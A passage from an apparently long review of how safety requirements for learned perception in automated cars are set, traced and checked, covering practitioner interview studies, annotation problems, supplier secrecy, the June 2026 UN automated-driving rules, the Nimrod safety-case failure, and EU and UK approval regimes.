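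According to Habibullah and colleagues, this traditional method works up to a point but becomes particularly difficult to apply to learned components. One participant could use the vehicle's function to derive roughly how accurate the perception had to be, but not how precisely annotators had to draw their bounding boxes. The necessary precision depends on how the software works, so the software's developers have to translate the requirement again, and details get lost in the process.

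The participants also had no agreed measure of success. One asked whether a detector would be good enough if it found every object but half of its reports were false. No single answer could suit every car, because the accuracy a detector needs also depends on other parts, such as the tracker in the LiDAR example.

One participant described using redundancy, with several sensors and algorithms running in parallel, so that each has to meet only a reasonable requirement. Suppose a car meets one obstacle an hour and hits any it fails to detect. With a limit of one collision in a billion hours, a single detector could miss at most one obstacle in a billion. If three detectors fail independently and any one of them can stop the car, each may miss one in 1,000. Their independence needs its own evidence, as it did for BMW's sensors.

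The 2024–25 interviews focused on annotation, so they add little about the step from operational to component requirements. BMW's engineers criticised vagueness in ISO 21448, and York has not written its guidance on validating component requirements. Both are better confirmation than the interviews.

### Choosing what the car should measure

Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, propose a process for choosing which quantities a car should measure about its own performance while driving. They developed it in autotech.agil, a German research project with about 40 partner institutions. The paper contains lessons from that project but no interview, survey or measurement data.

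The process has four roles. Safety engineers start from the hazards and list what the car would need to measure. Function experts make a second list from known faults, such as dirt on a lens or an overheated computer. Coordinators merge the two lists and remove duplicates, and system architects work out whether the car's hardware and software can provide each measurement.

In the paper's example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing. The safety engineers want to monitor the probability that the detector misses a pedestrian, but the car can't measure this directly. The function experts suggest substitutes, such as the network's estimate of its own uncertainty, the weather and the time of day. A safety case would need evidence that these substitutes change when the detector misses more people. In the study of ten interviewees, Heyn and colleagues found that practitioners were unsure how a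 model's confidence relates to whether its output is correct.

Schubert and colleagues deliberately leave out thresholds, so the process produces a list of indicators and the connections needed to obtain them, but not the values at which the car should slow down or stop. Before the project had defined roles, it was often unclear who had to specify what, and function experts often saw requests for indicators as an extra burden. The team judged that separate roles and joint workshops helped, but had no comparison project to test this against.

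### What annotators should label

Developers train and test a detector on recorded images in which annotators have marked the objects. One company in the 2021–22 interviews specified its data in Word documents that set out how much to collect and how it should be distributed. Other participants found it hard to say what such a document should contain. One wanted to know how to tell whether a dataset included a wide enough variety of children, not just enough children.

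Six of the ten people in the other 2023 study said that requirements on variety or criteria for completeness were missing. A requirement that images contain a road, for example, doesn't specify what kind of road. One developer was told to collect data in varying weather and asked what that meant. Five of the ten also said that the safety standards their companies used lacked suitable guidance for machine learning. That complaint is now partly out of date, because ISO/PAS 8800 has covered the data for learned components since 2024.

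One engineer said their team worried less about a bounding box that was two pixels off than about inconsistent labels. Hundreds of annotators had interpreted the specification differently, so an object could belong to one class in one image and another class in the next. In a workshop that Heyn and colleagues held to check their findings, consistency received the most votes of any annotation problem, but only about five of 31, one more than correctness.

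The 2024–25 interviews confirm the problem. Gaps in the instructions for unusual cases came up in 16 of the 19. For example, it was unclear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Unclear rules on this could leave real training data with the same gap that made SMIRK reject a construction worker. One data scientist pointed out that guidelines can't be concise and also cover every detail.

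Interviewees also reported that annotators skip difficult cases to meet quotas. This can make test results look too good. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians, 50 of them mostly hidden behind parked cars. A detector that finds the 950 visible people and misses all 50 hidden ones has a true miss rate of 5%. If the annotators skipped 40 of the hidden people, the test would count only ten misses among 960 pedestrians, or about 1%, and the detector would pass a 2% limit that it should fail. A data requirement of the kind AMLAS calls for could specify how much of a person must be visible before annotators have to label them.

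Manual checks can catch such errors, but Saeeda and colleagues describe one case in which time pressure reduced the checks from 10% of the work to 5%. If annotators have mislabelled 40 objects in the same way, reviewers who check a random 10% of objects have about a 1.5% chance of missing every error. At 5%, the chance rises to about 13%. Tight budgets can also cause errors, and one interviewee estimated that correcting them cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start.

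Saeeda and colleagues used the same interviews to compile a list of 18 recurring types of annotation error, such as wrong classes, inaccurate boxes and badly synchronised sensors. Practitioners who reviewed the list found it useful for tracing causes and reviewing suppliers. The researchers had removed every code that came up three times or fewer. This makes the list easier to use, but an error that few people have noticed may still be dangerous, so a hazard analysis can't rely on the list alone.

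### What suppliers and car makers keep from each other

Car makers buy much of their software from suppliers. Traditionally, a purchasing manager sends a specification to several vendors and picks the cheapest. One participant in 2021–22 said this was already hard with conventional software and didn't work at all for learned perception. His company chose suppliers it could work with to discuss and adapt the work without renegotiating the contract every time.

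The necessary information may still not reach the people who need it. An interviewee from 2024–25 said that annotators sometimes don't understand why they are labelling certain things. A system safety engineer said that a normal supplier shows its development details only at joint reviews on site, because they are its intellectual property. A developer in the study of ten people couldn't tell whether a mistake came from classification, planning or execution, because the supplier would not disclose the details. Four of the ten described such models as black boxes, but all the published quotations about supplier secrecy come from this one developer.

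A car maker may know the roads and speeds while its supplier knows the detector's weaknesses, so neither can complete a linking argument alone.

Heyn and colleagues recommend less restrictive protection of intellectual property, but the car maker may not need the network itself. For a calculation like ISCaP's, it needs the miss rate in each condition, a description of the test data, and figures on how long misses last. A contract could require the supplier to provide these without revealing how the network works. But the two companies would first have to agree on the measures. One supplier said that car makers were pushing for better-defined quality metrics, which his company found very hard to develop.

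### Requirements that follow the data

Two participants in 2021–22 said that clients sometimes send precise requirements that cannot be met with the data supplied. For example, no annotator can draw a box accurate to 5% around a distant pedestrian who is only a few pixels tall. The client then has to collect better images or relax the requirement.

The ODD can change in a similar way. The system safety engineer said that the team looks for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, restricts the function to exclude them, and repeats this until the remaining conditions are acceptable. These restrictions make up the ODD, so the team can't fully specify it at the start. In 2024–25, a researcher at a supplier said that annotation requirements were still defined mostly ad hoc and evolved alongside data collection.

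Changing requirements during development can be reasonable. Excluding wet roads, for example, was one sound way to repair the argument for the driverless truck. But a new ODD can make old test data unrepresentative, and a relaxed component requirement can raise the risk for the whole vehicle. If a detector can't meet a limit of one dangerous miss in 10,000 encounters and the team accepts one in 1,000 instead, crashes from these misses become ten times as frequent unless another part of the car compensates. Engineers with a linking argument can recalculate the risk before they accept the change. SMIRK's team had no such calculation when they tested repeated misses against a looser limit than the one in their specification.

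### Trace links after retraining

Seven of the 19 participants in 2021–22 mentioned traceability. One said that when a car misses a performance target, it is hard to find the responsible module, because the modules may each work as intended but behave strangely together. Another wanted a record of exactly which data the team had used to train each model.

The later interviews confirm that such records can be missing. One research head couldn't trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem, and said version conflicts had destroyed 15% of the team's annotations for 3D sensor data. Saeeda and colleagues recommend linking every batch of labels to the version of the guidelines that the annotators followed. They describe version-controlled guidelines as current industry practice but also list a lack of version control as a problem. Practice may differ between companies or teams.

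There is less direct evidence about what happens to the links after retraining. Saeeda and Abraham infer a backlog of tests partly from an interviewee's remark that new software can make the same hardware behave differently. Their inference is plausible, but none of these studies counted the out-of-date links in a requirements database.

A machine-learning engineer from Cruise said the main requirement for a new model was that any regression be justified by a more important improvement elsewhere. To apply this rule, a team needs to know how each change affects the vehicle. For example, a new detector might cut collisions with other cars from eight to four per 100 million kilometres but raise collisions with pedestrians from one to two. The total would fall from nine to six, yet the new detector could cause more deaths. If the trace links lead only to an overall accuracy score, the team can't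 see this trade-off.

### A tool that looks for missing links

Almendra (2023) built a tool called ARCADE that searches for gaps in this kind of record. Almendra's doctoral thesis at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, *On the Integration of Requirements Engineering and Assurance Case Development*, concerns safety-critical systems in general.

ARCADE takes hazards, requirements and other entries from the project management tools that teams already use, such as Jira. It converts them into short statements, for example that requirement 12 mitigates hazard 3. A reasoner, a program that applies logical rules to such statements, then checks them for contradictions and gaps. For example, a query could reveal that no requirement mitigates hazard 4. ARCADE also uses the statements to generate parts of an assurance case in GSN.

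Before building ARCADE, Almendra surveyed practitioners on combining requirements work with assurance cases. They expected this to raise awareness of safety and to help teams create trace links and identify necessary evidence earlier. They thought the best times to do it were when writing requirements and analyzing change requests. Almendra later tried the tool on two public datasets and found traceability gaps. He also asked practitioners about its features and concluded that it could help software and safety teams work together. This evaluation collected opinions and examples, so it doesn't show whether teams that use ARCADE build safer systems.

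A search for missing links also won't find links that are out of date. After a network is retrained, a requirement may still link to a test report on the old network. ACCESS, which was tried on an underwater vehicle, deals with part of this problem by rechecking evidence when an engineering model changes. For a learned detector, a team could store the versions of the requirement, annotation guidelines, dataset and network with each link, and have a program flag the link whenever one of them changes. This would work only if engineers recorded every retraining run where the program could find it.

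## The United Nations rules of June 2026

The engineers in these interviews described gaps in records that outsiders rarely see, and new United Nations rules would give government authorities a reason to ask about those gaps. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) voted for two regulations, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both require a safety case, and their technical requirements are meant to match.

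The rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), these systems start at SAE Level 3, where the driver may look away from the road in some situations but must take over when asked. The rules do not cover assistance functions such as adaptive cruise control. No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry on a website that indexes and summarises the forum's documents.

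### Two treaties

No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is still a draft in a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July. It becomes law unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, so the earliest date is about 30 January 2027. It will not apply in countries that object or that give notice that they don't intend to apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the vote, which was too early for No. 185.

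The GTR falls under a 1998 treaty that the United States has also joined. It entered the treaty's registry on 24 June 2026. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve members voted for it, including the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

A GTR puts duties on governments, not directly on manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to start a process to adopt all or part of it in national law. A member that decides it can't do so must tell the forum why. China has announced national rules based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. In July 2026 NHTSA opened a year-long comment period on an update of its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. The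 GTR therefore does not yet oblige an American developer such as Waymo to submit a safety case in the United States.

### What the safety case has to show

A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told WP.29 that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case, and monitoring in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, describes the safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence, the same three parts as in Adelard's notation. Together, these parts have to show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk.

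The system must also be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the rules prescribe no fixed performance metrics, but the manufacturer has to support its case with simulation, tests on closed tracks and validation on real roads across the whole ODD.

Manufacturers therefore have to work out for themselves how safe a competent and careful driver is. One might use the crash rates of human drivers on the same roads, while another might simulate an attentive driver in each dangerous scenario. These methods can give different results. A fleet that rarely has rear-end collisions could beat the average crash rate and still react later than an attentive driver when a child runs out from between parked cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed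 text for the official guidance would have manufacturers explain how they apply the benchmark and let them combine several approaches, without presuming that any one is better.

Late amendments to the GTR added more specific duties, which GlobalAutoRegs lists. The manufacturer must document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. For SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency-braking system, one limitation would be that the simulator gives all pedestrians the same radar signature. Another amended paragraph covers how an automated driving feature responds to failures, for example by using a fallback, redundant parts or different kinds of system for the same task, or by switching functions off.

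### What the audit and the tests can find

The manufacturer's safety management system must cover the driving system's whole life and is subject to audit. The headings in the draft guidance show that auditors would look at areas including the principles and objectives of the safety policy, the company's recognition of the risks in its activities, and its organisational structure, safety culture, training and communication channels. Such an audit would probably have raised questions at Uber, whose self-driving unit had no formal safety plan before the crash in Tempe.

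Auditors can check that a process exists more easily than they can check that it works. In July 2026, one proposal for the guidance replaced a sentence about ensuring "effective communication channels" with one about whether the channels exist. Another deleted the expectation that staff develop their competence through structured training, and referred instead to having training plans and keeping them up to date. GlobalAutoRegs summarises both. Under wording like this, a company could pass an audit of its communication because it has a reporting system, even if its engineers never read each other's warnings. The process claims in Aurora's published tree have the same weakness.

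Sidley writes that authorities would evaluate whether the manufacturer's evidence and test environments are suitable, and could require demonstrations, audits or additional tests. One amendment clarifies that the detailed provisions for confirmatory track tests apply when somebody conducts or requires them, so a track test by the authority doesn't seem to be automatic.

A confirmatory test can expose a badly overstated claim but will probably miss a moderately overstated one. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car fails in one encounter in 10,000, and the authority stages 100 encounters. If the true rate is one in 100, the authority has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the true rate is one in 1,000, ten times worse than claimed, the chance is only about 10%. The authority can't run enough tests to check claims about rare failures, so it has to judge the manufacturer's argument.

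### Reports after deployment

Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service and report what the draft GTR calls critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. Each vehicle also needs a recorder for safety-relevant data. The June amendments require images to be recorded from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, the images would have covered the whole period from the radar's first detection of Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. In San Francisco, if the seven seconds after the event had been counted from the robotaxi's contact with the woman, the images would have ended 1.8 seconds before the car finally stopped.

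The choice of reportable events matters as much as the recording. One draft example in the guidance is a car's failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' term for a safe stop. The word "mitigated" avoids Koopman's objection to "minimal". In the July 2026 version, the car fails if it doesn't reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. The drafters removed a provision about where the car stops and left that problem for later.

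This definition would not cover a mistake in the safety case itself. Cruise's robotaxi dragged a woman underneath it while pulling over, which its designers had intended it to do after a side impact. If the safety case had described that response, the car would arguably have carried it out correctly. The manufacturer would presumably still have to report the collision, but not because the car had stopped in the wrong way.

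GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission has also studied measurements that could give earlier warning. The Commission tested how well simple measures distinguish crashes from normal driving, using an American dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, and the time to a collision at current speeds scored 0.832. Measures like these apply to the whole vehicle, so an unusually short distance shows that something went wrong but not whether the detector, the prediction or the planner was responsible.

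### How far down the requirements go

The requirements appear to stop at the driving system and its features. The summary of the GTR in GlobalAutoRegs describes a safety case for the system's ability to perform the entire driving task safely. The paragraph on failures goes one level lower, because describing redundancy requires naming the parts that replace each other. But the published summaries mention no limit on how often a part such as a camera may miss a pedestrian, and no duty to derive one.

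The rules are also supposed to suit any technology. The mandate for the next phase of work, which runs until early 2029, calls for performance-based and technology-neutral provisions. A maximum miss rate for an object detector would apply only to cars that have an object detector, and a car driven by a single learned model like SimLingo doesn't. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the drafting group first identify the problems with end-to-end systems, then discuss whether they need specific requirements, and only then consider amendments. Its paper mentions limited insight into how the model decides, behaviour that is hard to reproduce, and the difficulty of finding the cause of a crash.

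A manufacturer could therefore submit a chain of probabilities like ISCaP's, or it could argue mainly from tests of the whole car. The authority may find one argument more convincing, but the rules don't seem to require the chain of probabilities.

This could change if authorities could approve a driving system as a separate technical unit, as they already do with some other vehicle equipment. The United Kingdom has examined this option in a paper. A supplier could have its system assessed once and sell it for several types of vehicle. But somebody would have to divide the requirements between the supplier's system and the rest of the car, for example by stating how quickly the brakes must respond. According to the paper, the likely difficulties are dividing the requirements, suppliers withholding information and unclear legal responsibility. Engineers in the Swedish interviews reported similar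 problems with their suppliers. The British paper suggests flexible approaches in which the companies share the safety management requirements and test the system in actual vehicles.

The regulation also has gaps in its trace links. Another British paper identifies requirements in No. 185 that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no corresponding requirement. An authority that worked through only the assessment section could overlook a manufacturer's duty under another section. The options the paper raises for the drafters include aligning, simplifying or removing the assessment section.

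### A red light from the regulation to the detector

According to UN News, manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems comply with traffic rules. The table shows how a manufacturer could trace one such rule, stopping at a red light, down to the software that recognises traffic lights. The numbers are invented, and the last column is based on the summaries by UN News, GlobalAutoRegs and the law firms.

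| Step | Example | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The car stops at red lights everywhere in its ODD | Yes |
| Evidence for the whole car | Simulation, track tests and road tests | Yes, without a fixed pass mark |
| Tolerated failures | At most one violation per 100,000 red lights | The remaining risk must be reasonable; the number is open |
| Distance | The software recognises the light at least 46 metres before the stop line | Open |
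| Recognition | It fails to do so at no more than one red light in 200,000 | Open |
| Test data | Recordings include low sun, rain and partly hidden lights | Open |
| Failure of a part | The car has a defined response if the camera stops working | Yes |
| After deployment | The manufacturer monitors the fleet and reports serious occurrences | Yes; a separate count of missed lights is open |

The 46 metres is the calculated stopping distance of a car that drives at 50 km/h, reacts within 1 second and brakes at 3 m/s². The manufacturer allocates half of the tolerated failures to recognition and the other half to the planner, the brakes and everything else. By the 3/N rule, the manufacturer would need about 600,000 red lights without a late recognition to support the limit of one in 200,000.

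Without the open steps, the authority can't judge a component figure such as the 87% of images in which Adelard's example detector identifies traffic lights. If the detector keeps missing the same lights from image to image, the car may fail to recognise 13% of lights, 26,000 times the limit in the table. To rule this out, the authority has to ask for the recognition rate per light, because apparently no rule obliges the manufacturer to supply it.

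### The draft guidance

Some of these open steps could be addressed in the Guidance and Interpretation Document, which explains the regulatory text and gives examples. It is meant to help manufacturers and authorities in different countries interpret the requirements consistently, and it covers the safety case, simulation, audits and reporting. GlobalAutoRegs points out that the document doesn't create new obligations. Even a detailed example of a component requirement would therefore show authorities what good evidence looks like without obliging anyone to produce it.

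The drafters dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes at one meeting in Brussels in July 2026. WP.29 is due to consider the revised text in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If No. 185 enters into force in January, the first applicants may have to work with a draft of the guidance.

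### A developer arguing its own case

The developer writes the safety case, chooses the evidence and wants the product approved. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, is the classic account of what can go wrong. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave found that the safety case BAE Systems had prepared for the aircraft a few years earlier was full of errors, and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case largely as paperwork to confirm this.

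An autonomous vehicle has no such history, but its developer may have driven millions of miles without a serious crash, which can encourage the same assumption. Cruise had driven more than five million miles before one of its robotaxis injured a pedestrian. Rushby's systematic search for defeaters is one response to this problem.

Under the UN approach, an authority examines the safety case before approval, and reports from the road can reveal what it missed. UL 4600 also relies on independent assessment. Both safeguards help, but the Nimrod had versions of both. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the safety case without properly checking BAE's work. When a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in 2004, nobody thoroughly re-examined the safety case in response. An assessor needs the time, expertise and underlying data to disagree with the developer, and somebody has to connect each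 report from the road to the claim it contradicts.

Under No. 185, much would depend on one assessor. Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competence of approval authorities also apply to countries that receive an approved vehicle, and the United Kingdom answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. This avoids dozens of reviews of the same safety case. But if the granting authority overlooks a false assumption, such as one about pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, the other countries will still accept the approval. The US relies on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, so a US version of the GTR might not include any independent review before sale.

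### Approval in Europe and Britain

The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, when the European Commission adopted Regulation 2022/1426. Besides setting performance requirements and tests, the regulation requires documentation from the manufacturer demonstrating that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its life. It also gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Engineers can divide this limit among hazards and components, although the manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify doing so.

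Eriksson argued in November 2026 that European approval tests the behaviour of the whole vehicle and leaves uncertainty to be resolved on the road. This is hard to avoid, at least for deaths. By the 3/N rule, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show that it meets the indicative limit, which would take 1,000 vehicles, each driving 12 hours a day, almost seven years. The authority can reduce the uncertainty by asking for evidence about components, which accumulates much faster, or it can reduce the harm by limiting how many vehicles use the system. The EU has limited the number of vehicles. In a 2026 amendment, the European Commission set additional safety requirements for automated valet parking before allowing approvals in unlimited numbers. These systems drive at very low speed in parking areas, where a remaining fault is less likely to kill anyone.

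Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up a statement of safety principles. The draft principles have to serve two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make Britain's roads safer overall. The first aim is close to the UN benchmark, while the second also covers effects outside the vehicle, such as other drivers' reactions to it. Both aims concern road traffic, so engineers still have to derive a detector's requirements themselves.

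The Act is stricter about candour. A company can commit a criminal offence by withholding safety information or giving false information, and the Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes rather than assign blame. The threat of prosecution could make a developer more careful about what it tells an authority, but it does little about the sincere overconfidence that Haddon-Cave described. An inspector can find a false assumption that the developer honestly believed, though usually only after an incident.
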